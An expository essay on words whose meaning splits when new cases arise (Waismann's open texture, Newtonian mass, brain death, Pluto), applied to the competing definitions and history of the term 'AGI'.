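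More information of this kind may not help when the word is contested. Imagine that a law gives a free rail ticket to anyone who is "not free to visit close family", and the woman who wants to go to Glasgow applies for one. The clerk can check her income, the price of the ticket and her sister's address, and still not know whether she qualifies. He will give her the ticket if he agrees with Cohen, but turn her away if he agrees with Rawls that poverty affects only the worth of her liberty. Another clerk may make the opposite decision.

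Gallie recognised that a contest over a word can do more harm than good, either by frustrating the activity the word is meant to encourage or by dividing people too bitterly. He wondered whether the contest over "democracy" was more likely to inflame conflicts between nations than to improve their governments. The rail ticket is an easier problem, because the legislature can replace "not free" with an income limit. The clerk would then know what to do without anyone having to settle what freedom is, and Berlin and Cohen could both have supported the change.

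## When criteria that used to agree come apart: mass, death and planet

An income limit that is exact to the pound would let the clerk decide most applications for a free rail ticket. But eventually a student whose only money is a loan will apply, and the legislature may never have decided whether a loan counts as income.

Friedrich Waismann thought that almost every word for things in the world has gaps of this kind. These gaps help explain how a word can work well for centuries and then stop working, even though nobody has changed its meaning.

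### Waismann's giant cat

Waismann, who had belonged to the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, introduced the idea in 1945 as an argument against verificationism, the theory that a sentence's meaning is the method of checking whether it is true. His German name for the idea means "porosity of concepts". Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, blames the English translation, "open texture", for much later confusion.

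*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes Waismann's main example at length. Someone checks the sentence "There is a cat next door" by going to look, sees the cat, pats it and makes it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Waismann thought that nothing in the established use of "cat" decides between these answers.

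Exact scientific definitions have the same gaps. In Waismann's day, chemists could identify gold by the lines in its spectrum. Waismann imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes all the chemical tests but also gives off a new kind of radiation. Chemists had defined gold well enough to tell it from other metals and had no reason to go further.

He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people actually waver over whether some colours are pink. "Gold" has open texture because people don't waver over it now but could if an unforeseen case arose. He called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness", and said that more accurate rules can cure vagueness but not open texture, because we can't write a rule for a case we haven't thought of. *Why Open Texture?* (Imocrante and Zanetti, 2020) borrows an example from Fenner Tanswell. Suppose everyone agrees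 on the exact number of hairs below which a person is bald. That rule settles every ordinary case, but not whether a two-headed person with hair on only one head is bald.

One reply is that science determines what words like "gold" apply to. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, so they could count the protons in Waismann's radiating substance to find out whether it is gold. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but they point out that science isn't the only reason to classify things. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, even though biologists group them with oranges.

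The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea of open texture to law, most famously with the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, mentions electric wheelchairs and Segways as cases where it is unclear whether the rule applies. Thornton argues that Hart was describing something closer to ordinary vagueness in law, and an electric wheelchair does seem less strange than Waismann's giant cat. Either way, a park keeper who stops the first Segway has to decide whether it counts as a vehicle.

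"Mother" is an even more familiar example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who gave birth, so nobody had to say which of the two made her the mother. Then doctors learned to fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in another woman. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask who the "real" mother is then. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that speakers can decide how the word applies in the new cases, let it take on more than one sense, or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

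A judge who has to decide which woman is a child's legal mother can't settle the question by introducing new terms. In 1993 the Supreme Court of California chose the woman who had supplied the egg, because she, rather than the woman who gave birth, had intended to raise the child. Under English law, the mother is the woman who gives birth. Both rules fit how people used the word "mother" before fertility clinics existed.

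This example supports Hanoch Ben-Yami's criticism, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), that Waismann was wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness. There are two clear standards and each woman meets one of them, whereas a colour between pink and red lies in the middle of a smooth range. Ben-Yami also complains that Waismann mixes up questions of meaning with questions of knowledge. We can find out whether the animal next door is a clever robot by opening it up, but we could know everything about the giant cat and still not know what to call it.

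### Newton's mass

A similar split happened in physics. Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that nothing settled which of two quantities Newton and his followers meant by "mass".

In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass stays the same however fast it moves. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, no single quantity fits both statements. Rest mass, *m*, is the same at every speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives too little momentum. Relativistic mass, *M*, is momentum divided by velocity, so it gives the right momentum by definition, but it increases with speed. If *v* is the speed of the body and *c* the speed of light, then:

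*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

| Speed | Relativistic mass divided by rest mass |
|---|---|
| The Earth in its orbit (about 30 km per second) | 1.000000005 |
| The comet of 1680 at its closest to the Sun (about 530 km per second) | 1.0000016 |
| Half the speed of light | 1.15 |
| Nine tenths of the speed of light | 2.3 |

Newton worked out the orbit of that comet in his *Principia*. Even there the two quantities differ by less than two parts in a million, and at the Earth's orbital speed they differ by five micrograms in a kilogram. Newton had no reason to distinguish them and no instrument that could.

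Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" "partially refers" to both rest mass and relativistic mass, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. On this view, what Newton wrote about mass was true if it holds for both quantities, which is the supervaluationist rule with two sharpenings. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" holds for both, so it was true. "A body keeps the same mass when it speeds up" holds for rest mass but not for relativistic mass, so it was neither true nor false.

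Field later described an older case of the same thing in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people didn't distinguish mass from weight, and on the surface of the Earth they didn't need to. But a 60 kg statue on the Moon has three times the mass of a 20 kg statue on Earth and only about half the weight, because the Moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's. Field thinks there is no fact about which statue is "heavier" in the old sense of the word. He adds that future physicists may find distinctions that we are missing today.

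A common reply is that Newton's mass was rest mass. One argument for this is that Newton thought of mass as the quantity of matter in a body, which shouldn't depend on its speed. That argument is a good one, but Newton relied just as heavily on momentum being mass times velocity, and we can't know which principle he would have given up. Another argument is that physicists today usually mean rest mass when they say "mass". This is weaker, because they made that choice long after Newton. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, dates much of the decline of relativistic mass to the previous fifteen years. He attributes it to articles arguing over which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners, and to the habits of particle physicists. Einstein had already advised keeping to rest mass because, he said, relativistic mass has no clear definition (translated in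 Petkov, *On Relativistic Mass*).

The two quantities stopped agreeing in practice around 1900, when physicists could study electrons from radium moving at up to nine tenths of the speed of light. Bending the path of an electron at that top speed takes a magnet 2.3 times as strong as Newton's formula gives with the rest mass. Physicists can calculate this correctly with either definition of mass, so nobody had to choose between them right away, and teachers and textbook writers could take most of a century to do so.

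### When the choice doesn't matter

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, explains why imprecise definitions usually do little harm in science. Some assumptions about a thing clearly belong to its definition, others clearly don't, and there may be no answer about the rest. One of his examples is "atom". Suppose that, by definition, atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, each element has its own kind, and they combine in simple whole-number ratios. Nothing settles whether having a nucleus is also part of the definition, but this doesn't matter because everything that meets the other conditions has a nucleus. Papineau advises leaving a definition alone if it picks out the same thing however we resolve the doubtful parts, and tightening it if it doesn't.

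If a word applies to the same existing cases under every sharpening, it doesn't matter which sharpening a person uses. Two people can use different ones all their lives and never disagree about a case they encounter. But if someone discovers an object or invents a machine that the word covers under only one of their sharpenings, they will disagree about it, even though neither has changed what they mean by the word.

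"Tall" doesn't meet this condition, because precise definitions of it routinely classify real men differently. "AGI" once met it, if Toner is right about early AI systems.

A split between sharpenings isn't enough to cause trouble, as the example of mass shows. Somebody also has to need a single answer.

### Death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, it made no difference whether a doctor thought of death as the end of heartbeat, breathing or brain function. The brain stem drives breathing, so when it fails, breathing stops and the heart runs out of oxygen within minutes. If the heart stops first, the brain loses its blood supply and breathing stops too.

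In 1952, during a polio epidemic in Copenhagen, the anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen kept paralysed patients alive by having medical students pump air into their lungs by hand, in shifts. Mechanical ventilators soon replaced the students. A heart has its own pacemaker and can beat without the brain as long as it gets oxygen, so ventilators produced a new kind of patient, whose heart kept beating although the brain seemed to have completely stopped working. In 1959 two French doctors, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described 23 such patients and called their condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

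| Patient | Dead when circulation ends for good | Dead when the whole brain stops for good | Dead when consciousness ends for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asleep | alive | alive | alive |
| A man found cold the morning after a heart attack | dead | dead | dead |
| A patient on a ventilator whose whole brain has stopped | alive | dead | dead |
| A permanently unconscious patient who breathes unaided | alive | alive | dead |

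Some philosophers, including Robert Veatch, have defended the standard in the last column, but legislators haven't adopted it. Most people regard a patient who breathes unaided as clearly alive, so for them the standard isn't an acceptable way to make "dead" more precise. Opponents of the whole-brain standard likewise regard a patient with warm skin and a beating heart as clearly alive.

Hospitals couldn't leave the third row undecided. Doctors needed to know whether they could turn off the ventilator, and whether they would be killing someone if they did. Transplant surgeons needed to know whether a heart donor was already dead, because taking the heart out of a living donor kills the donor. Christiaan Barnard had performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967.

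In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient had to be unresponsive even to intense pain, have no reflexes, make no movements, and be unable to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the result. Doctors had to repeat the tests a day later and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs as causes. The committee gave two practical reasons for the change: these patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and outdated criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplant.

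Critics have objected ever since that a need for organs is no evidence that anyone is dead. Doctors already knew which functions had stopped in these patients, and had to decide how to treat them. The objection would be serious if the committee had been trying to discover a fact that doctors had overlooked, but the consequences are relevant to a decision about treatment. They also gave the committee a reason to prefer one answer.

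Courts had to decide too. People accused of murder argued that turning off the ventilator, rather than the attack, had killed their victims. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected this defence from a man who had hit his victim with a baseball bat.

Starting with Kansas in 1970, several American states passed laws on brain death, but the wording varied, so a patient could in principle be legally dead in one state and alive in the next. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most states adopted in some form, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. Doctors choose the tests, following accepted medical standards.

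The Act settled the third row of the table, but its own criteria no longer always give the same answer. Some patients who pass every bedside test for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control the body's water balance. They are dead by the accepted medical tests, but not all functions of their brains have stopped. The word "irreversible" is also a problem. When donors die because their hearts have stopped, surgeons often wait only about five minutes before removing organs. Doctors could sometimes restart a heart after that long, but they have already decided not to try.

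These gaps matter most when a family disagrees with the doctors. In 2013 doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law doesn't allow doctors to declare brain death against a patient's religious beliefs. She remained on a ventilator there until 2018, and each state issued its own death certificate for her.

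The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the Act, began revising it in 2021. Its drafters considered replacing "irreversible" with "permanent", naming the brain functions that have to stop, and giving families a right to object. They couldn't agree, and the commission paused the project in 2023.

Coining separate words, as physicists did with the two kinds of mass, would solve only part of the problem. Doctors already say "brain-dead", but the laws on burial, inheritance, homicide and organ donation all depend on whether a person is dead. Robert Truog, an intensive care doctor, has proposed that organ donation depend instead on consent and on whether it harms the patient. His proposal would let surgeons remove organs without settling what death is, but it would mean accepting that they sometimes kill their donors, which few legislators are likely to vote for.

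### Planet

In 1950, Waismann gave "A planet is a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock example of a simple definition. Shapiro and Roberts remark that it may not have been the best choice, given what has happened since. Even in 1950, it would have made every asteroid a planet. Astronomers managed anyway because the bodies they called planets were also much bigger than asteroids, round, and mostly alone in their orbits.

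Pluto was the doubtful case. Astronomers discovered it in 1930 and at first thought it might be about as massive as the Earth. In 1978 they discovered its moon Charon, whose orbit showed that Pluto has only about 0.2 per cent of the Earth's mass. From 1992 they found many other icy bodies in the same region. All were smaller than Pluto, so astronomers could still call Pluto a planet and exclude the others without explaining why.

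In January 2005 Mike Brown, Chad Trujillo and David Rabinowitz discovered Eris on images from the Palomar Observatory in California. It seemed to be slightly larger than Pluto. (Later measurements showed that it is slightly smaller but 27 per cent more massive.) Any size-based rule that counted Pluto as a planet would have to count Eris too.

The International Astronomical Union had to decide, partly for a bureaucratic reason. It is responsible for naming objects in the sky, and it has different procedures for planets and for minor bodies, so it couldn't give Eris an official name without knowing which it was. In August 2006 its members had several options:

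| What counts as a planet | Pluto | Eris | Planets known in August 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traditional nine, and nothing else | yes | no | 9 |
| Anything orbiting the Sun that is at least as big as Pluto | yes | yes | 10 |
| Anything round that orbits the Sun and isn't a moon | yes | yes | 12 |
| Only round bodies that dominate their orbits | no | no | 8 |

A committee proposed the third option. It would have added Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Charon, which the committee regarded as Pluto's partner in a double planet. Dozens more would probably have followed as astronomers measured other icy bodies. After a week of argument at a meeting in Prague, members voted for the fourth option. Under the definition they adopted, a planet orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has "cleared the neighbourhood" around its orbit. Pluto, Eris and Ceres fail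 the last condition, so they became dwarf planets. The new definition did more than settle borderline cases, since most people had considered Pluto a clear case of a planet.

Only about 400 of the union's roughly 9,000 members voted, which annoyed many of the others. Critics also objected to the definition itself. It covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, so the union needs a separate definition for the thousands of planets around other stars. Whether a body can clear its orbit also depends on where it is, so a planet like Mars might not qualify if it were far enough from the Sun. Alan Stern, who led the first space mission to Pluto, and other planetary scientists would rather classify worlds by their physical properties. Under their definition, large round moons are also planets, and the solar system has more than a hundred planets.

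This disagreement causes astronomers far less trouble than a disagreement about death causes hospitals. Astronomers can calculate the orbit of Eris or study the ice on Pluto without calling either a planet, and a geologist who uses the word for Saturn's moon Titan is unlikely to confuse her colleagues. The union has authority over official names but not everyday English, and in 2024 Arizona, where Pluto was discovered, made Pluto its official state planet.

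The requirement that a planet clear its neighbourhood is vague, but this causes less trouble than Stern and others suggest. They complain that no planet has done so completely, since thousands of asteroids share Jupiter's orbit and others cross the Earth's. In 2006 the astronomer Steven Soter divided the mass of each body by the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. The result was about 1.7 million for the Earth and about 5,000 for Mars, the lowest of the eight planets. For Ceres it was about 0.3, and for Pluto less than 0.1. Astronomers could therefore put the dividing line at 10, 100 or 1,000 and get the same eight planets, and they won't have to choose unless someone finds a body in between.

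## What "AGI" meant when no system was near it

The people who spread the term "AGI" needed a title for a book. They had no machine to classify, unlike the astronomers who argued over whether the word "planet" covered Pluto and Eris.

Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that their provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". For a while the title included both names. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter written for the book, gives its title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence".

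The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel and Pennachin objected to the term for two reasons. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built, for example, a very strong chess computer. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the claim that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud argued that people limit how fast a country can make weapons, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. Machines that could replace human brains in running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle would remove that limit. He needed the term only for this argument, so he said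 the machines wouldn't have to be conscious. He also expected them to be only roughly like people and to bypass human equivalence rather than reach it.

### A name for a community

Goertzel wanted a term that would bring people together. He told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, that a main goal was to attract money and volunteers for his own projects (*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, 2013). He also found that many researchers were interested in general intelligence but kept quiet about it to protect their reputations. He and Bruce Klein organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008.

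The conferences were open to any approach. Some participants started from logic, others from the mathematics of prediction or from models of human thinking. Earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one method, and Goertzel wanted to separate the two. A strict definition would have made this harder. For example, if he had defined AGI as a machine that reasons the way people do, mathematicians with no interest in imitating people might have stayed away.

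The participants did share a belief about how to do research. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research*, report Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" that building a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is a different kind of task from building a narrower one. Someone can accept this without knowing exactly how broad a system must be to count as AGI.

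Outsiders saw the term differently. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of work on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, calls it "a pejorative". In her view, it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, even though some supposedly frivolous work on games later helped the whole field. Mitchell and Bryson can both be right, since the term may have honoured some researchers' ambitions while belittling those of others.

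Goertzel had doubts about all three words. "Artificial" suggests a tool, and he didn't think of general intelligences only as tools. "General" is a problem because every real system will be better at some things than others. He thought nobody had a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. He still liked the term "well enough", partly because it recalls the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

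### Seven definitions

Even contributors to the book that popularised the term "AGI" disagreed about what it was. On the book's first page, Pennachin and Goertzel describe a program that solves varied problems and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Voss (2002), in the chapter *Essentials of general intelligence*, describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything".

Toner lists their definition with five later ones: two from OpenAI, one from Google DeepMind, one from its head, Demis Hassabis, and one from François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing puzzles that test how well machines handle unfamiliar problems. The table adds Gubrud's definition to these six.

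| Definition | What counts | Compared with whom | Over which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Output: whether the machine can replace a human brain | A person, wherever the work would otherwise need one | "Essentially any" phase of industrial or military operations |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Problem-solving, self-control and an inner life | Nobody | "A variety of problems" in a variety of domains |
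| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Output with economic value, and a high degree of autonomy | Humans, whom the system must outperform | "Most economically valuable work" |
| OpenAI, elsewhere | Being smarter | Humans, whom the system must surpass | Not listed; the system is "generally" smarter |
| Chollet | Learning: how efficiently the system acquires skills | Nobody | Skills outside its training data |
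| Google DeepMind | Capability | Humans, whom the system must at least match | "Most cognitive tasks" |
| Hassabis | The range of its cognitive capabilities | Humans, whom the system must match | Everything cognitive that humans can do |

Two organisations appear twice, with different standards. For example, a system that matched people at most cognitive tasks but could not make up a good joke might meet Google DeepMind's definition but not its chief executive's.

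Definitions of AGI also came to differ on physical work. Gubrud's examples included running mines and factories. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter doesn't include this restriction. Plumbing is economically valuable work, so a program without a robot body would have to make up for it in other work.

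### What kind of fuzziness this is

Some of the fuzziness is ordinary vagueness. A system that masters a new card game after ten rounds learns efficiently, and one that needs ten million doesn't, but Chollet's one-line definition gives no cutoff between them.

"Most" looks more exact because it normally means more than half, but we still have to decide what to count. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who each earn £20,000 a year and 40 surgeons who each earn £60,000. A system that outperforms all the clerks and none of the surgeons can do 60 per cent of the jobs, but those jobs account for only a third of the wages. Whether it can do "most economically valuable work" depends on whether we count jobs or wages.

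The human standard is unclear too. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that a definition may refer to the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person or an average, and that some discussions seem to compare the machine with all of humanity. A randomly chosen person scores close to zero on a task such as translating Finnish into Korean.

Better wording could fix much of this. OpenAI could specify wages rather than jobs and median workers rather than the best ones, and people who liked its definition would probably accept the change. But the definition would be no closer to Chollet's, because his uses a different criterion.

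Suppose one company trains a system on detailed records of every office job and every machine in every factory. The system does most paid work better than people do, but it can't learn a card game invented after its training. Another company builds a system that learns any new skill as fast as a bright teenager but doesn't yet know any law, medicine or accounting. Only the first system would be AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter, and only the second by Chollet's. Each clearly meets one definition and clearly fails the other, so neither is a borderline case. In the same way, an egg donor and the woman who gives birth each meet a different definition of "mother".

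In this respect "AGI" is ambiguous, and speakers can clarify it the way they clarify "child". Someone can say "I mean AGI in Chollet's sense" without departing from normal usage. "General" is ambiguous too, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) counts eight notions of generality in machine learning. Some researchers call a system general if it can already do many tasks, others if developers could train it to do any task, and others if it copes with data it has never seen.

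The meanings are still much closer together than the two meanings of "bat". None of the seven definitions covers a spam filter, and all but Pennachin and Goertzel's would cover a machine that could learn and do everything a person can. Taken literally, theirs excludes a machine without worries or feelings, even one that runs every mine and army in the world, which would be a clear example of what Gubrud meant. Since the definitions disagree about a clear case, they can't all be ways of making the same vague word more precise. Without the requirement of an inner life, the definitions come much closer to Toner's picture of a single cloud.

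Separate names, such as "work AGI" and "learning AGI", would end many misunderstandings, but some people would still argue about which one deserves attention. As Fletcher and Khan explain, Chollet objects that developers can achieve high performance at a task with enough data, so that performance shows little about how well the system generalises. He thinks that people who measure performance are measuring the wrong thing, so his objection is about more than the meaning of a word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to OpenAI's definition on the grounds that economic value is a contentious goal for research. They recommend treating disagreements about AGI as signs of conflicting values.

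This part of the dispute resembles Gallie's contests over art and democracy. Calling a system AGI credits it with a complex achievement, and people rank the parts of that achievement differently. The human mind is an obvious candidate for the exemplar Gallie required, and people disagree about whether its most important feature is the work it does, how fast it learns or what it feels. But not everyone accepts the exemplar. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, and some abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

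The comparison with justice is also limited, because many people who talk about AGI have a purpose that determines which criterion they need. A general worried about automated arms factories can ignore consciousness, but someone who wonders whether it is wrong to switch a machine off has to consider it.

### Early defences of a loose word

By 2013, people who wrote about AGI often heard that it was too ill-defined to discuss. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, answered this complaint in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). He agreed with Bertrand Russell that people cannot start with anything precise and have to achieve precision as they go along. As an example, he cited the physicist Milan Ćirković's point that mathematicians did not properly define "number" in the modern sense until the twentieth century, after the development of axiomatic set theory.

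Muehlhauser's own example was the self-driving car, an idea people had described in various vague ways since the 1930s. He asked which of these would qualify:

- a car that follows a cable buried in the road
- a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles by itself but could only make turns that someone had programmed in advance
- a 1995 car that crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2 per cent of the trip
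- Google's car, which by 2013 had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident but had trouble with snow and difficult merges

He thought the lack of an agreed answer hadn't hindered progress "very much", and that people needn't wait for a precise definition of AGI either. But he thought the term had to carry some information to be useful.

Both examples are good evidence that research can start without a definition, but AGI differs from both. Mathematicians had exact rules for adding and multiplying long before they could say what a number is. As Muehlhauser mentions in a footnote, engineers working on self-driving cars had exact measures, such as accident rates and how much of the time a car could drive unassisted, and they could see these improving. He admits that AI researchers also had many exact measures but found it hard to know how much progress on any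 of them contributed towards AGI.

In January 2014, about seven months after his post, the engineering association SAE International published a six-level scale of driving automation, from none to full. Carmakers were about to sell cars that could do part of the driving, and buyers, insurers and legislators would need to know which part.

Goertzel made a bolder defence with Pei Wang, another founder of the field, in the introduction to a 2012 collection. They call the precise definition of AGI "part of the subject matter" of AGI research, and accept that different theories may come with different concepts of it. This is similar to Cleland and Chyba's view that a definition of life has to wait for a theory. The parallel holds only if general intelligence is something a theory could discover. That is plausible for Chollet's definition, since there could be a theory of efficient learning, but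 much less plausible for OpenAI's, because which work has economic value depends on what people will pay for.

In his survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) thought that human-level AGI might be relatively straightforward to recognise. The evidence could be a machine passing the Turing test by convincing judges that it was human, or a robot graduating from school or university. He thought measuring partial progress was more controversial. He apparently did not expect people to disagree one day about whether AGI had already arrived.

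Not everyone accepted these defences. Muehlhauser quotes several AI researchers who declined to predict when machines would reach human level. William Uther replied that he didn't think "human level AGI" was well defined, and Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American AI society, considered the question unanswerable. But Muehlhauser also noticed that people who disliked any mention of "human-level" AI didn't object to contrasting narrow with general intelligence. The term worked well for making that contrast, but it was already causing trouble as the name of an event whose date people might predict.

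### Legg and Hutter's formula

Some researchers did want an exact definition. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", worked with Marcus Hutter on a mathematical measure of intelligence for any machine, however unlike a person. Legg and Hutter (2007) began with informal definitions by experts and extracted what they had in common. Muehlhauser sums up the result as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts and receives rewards, and an environment is anything it can act in, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their formula is:

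Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π), added up over every environment μ that a computer could simulate

The intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is its expected success in each possible environment, added up over all of them, with simpler environments counting for more. Success in an environment μ is measured by *V*(μ, π), the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The environment's complexity, *K*(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

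A toy version with three environments shows how this rewards breadth. The program lengths are invented, and far too short for real programs.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Chess specialist's success | All-rounder's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the right lever | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A small maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.03** | **0.20** |

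The all-rounder wins easily, although it is only half as good at chess. But program lengths depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the shortest chess program might be one bit long, which would raise the weight of chess to 1/2. The specialist would then score 0.50 and the all-rounder 0.44. Changing the language can alter program lengths only by a limited amount, but that can be enough to reverse a ranking, as it is here.

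Nobody can calculate the real measure either, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given environment. Even if someone could, they could use it to compare the intelligence of two machines but not to decide whether either was AGI, because the measure has no threshold. A journalist or a minister could not use it to find out when machines would be able to do people's jobs.

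The formula also ignores how much computing power an agent uses. Muehlhauser thought that an agent is more intelligent if it achieves the same results as another with far fewer resources, so he suggested dividing by the resources used. He also suggested giving more weight to environments people care about, since it matters more whether machines can do science than paint abstract art. This would make the measure more useful, but somebody would have to decide what people care about. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise universal measures of intelligence for presenting such choices as purely technical.

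### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, made a more practical proposal to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He then relaxed the test so that programs only had to be able to automate those jobs, whether or not any employer used them. One reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did.

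In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Muehlhauser explains that someone could make the test exact by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. He concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass all the exams.

OpenAI's charter has a similar emphasis on economically valuable work, so Nilsson's idea survived in a looser form. The exact version never caught on. It needs a list of jobs, a pass mark and somebody with the authority to set both, and in 2005 no company or government had a reason to pay for that. Every existing machine would have failed on any reasonable list. The test also measures only output, so it would not have satisfied people who cared about learning or an inner life.

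Muehlhauser's position shows how little this mattered at the time. He imagined a "Kludge AI" made by combining many narrow programs, and denied that it would have general intelligence, because it might not be able to transfer what it learned in one area to another. Yet he leaned towards the employment test as his working definition, and a Kludge AI with enough parts might pass it. He could hold both views because no machine was close to meeting either standard. But he remembered that experts had once expected a grandmaster-level chess program to be a sign that AGI was close, and he planned to pick a new definition "sometime in the next 20 years, as AGI draws nearer".

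## The argument that distance made the fuzziness harmless

In 2013 Muehlhauser could put off choosing a definition of AGI because the choice wouldn't have changed his view of any existing machine. Toner thinks that most people who used the word were in this position for years. Her argument is informal, but it comes down to roughly four premises and a conclusion:

1. The word's job was to point away from narrow systems, towards much more capable and general ones.
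2. Every definition of AGI excluded every system that existed.
3. No decision depended on which definition a speaker had in mind.
4. People expected machines to meet all the definitions at about the same time.
5. So the differences between the definitions did little harm.

Toner is most cautious about timing, saying only that it "used to seem possible" that the differences between definitions of AGI wouldn't matter much in practice. If AI had progressed smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, or from preschooler to PhD graduate, machines might have met all of them at roughly the same time.

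The safest premise is that no existing system met any definition of AGI. The nearest exception comes from an old sense of "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list a notion of generality from 1965, the ability to accept problems stated in a general language. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s with much this aim, could solve simple puzzles and logic problems. But it doesn't meet Gubrud's definition or any of the six on Toner's list, and nobody in the early 2000s would have called it AGI.

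### A cloud seen from far away

Toner draws AGI as a cloud of points, first from a distance and then from close up. To put numbers on the drawing, suppose a hiker is crossing a plain towards two towers 10 units apart, one straight ahead and the other beside it, at right angles to her path. From 1,000 units away, the towers are 0.6 degrees apart, slightly more than the width of the full Moon. If she points, a companion can set off in the right direction without knowing which tower she means. From 10 units away, the towers are 45 degrees apart, and the companion needs to know which one she means.

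The second tower could also stand directly behind the first, in the same direction but further away. Definitions of AGI can differ in either way. A machine that learns quickly and a machine that does most paid work have different abilities, like towers side by side. A machine that does all cognitive tasks has gone further in the same direction than one that does most of them.

| Distance to the nearer tower | Angle between towers side by side | Extra distance to a tower 10 units behind |
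|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6° | 1% |
| 100 | 5.7° | 10% |
| 10 | 45° | 100% |
| 1 | 84° | 1,000% |

Both kinds of difference look small from far away, but the walk from the front tower to the one behind it is 10 units long wherever the hiker starts. If she covers one unit a year, she will reach them ten years apart. That gap matters to somebody who has to meet her at "the tower", though not to somebody who only wants to know which way she is going.

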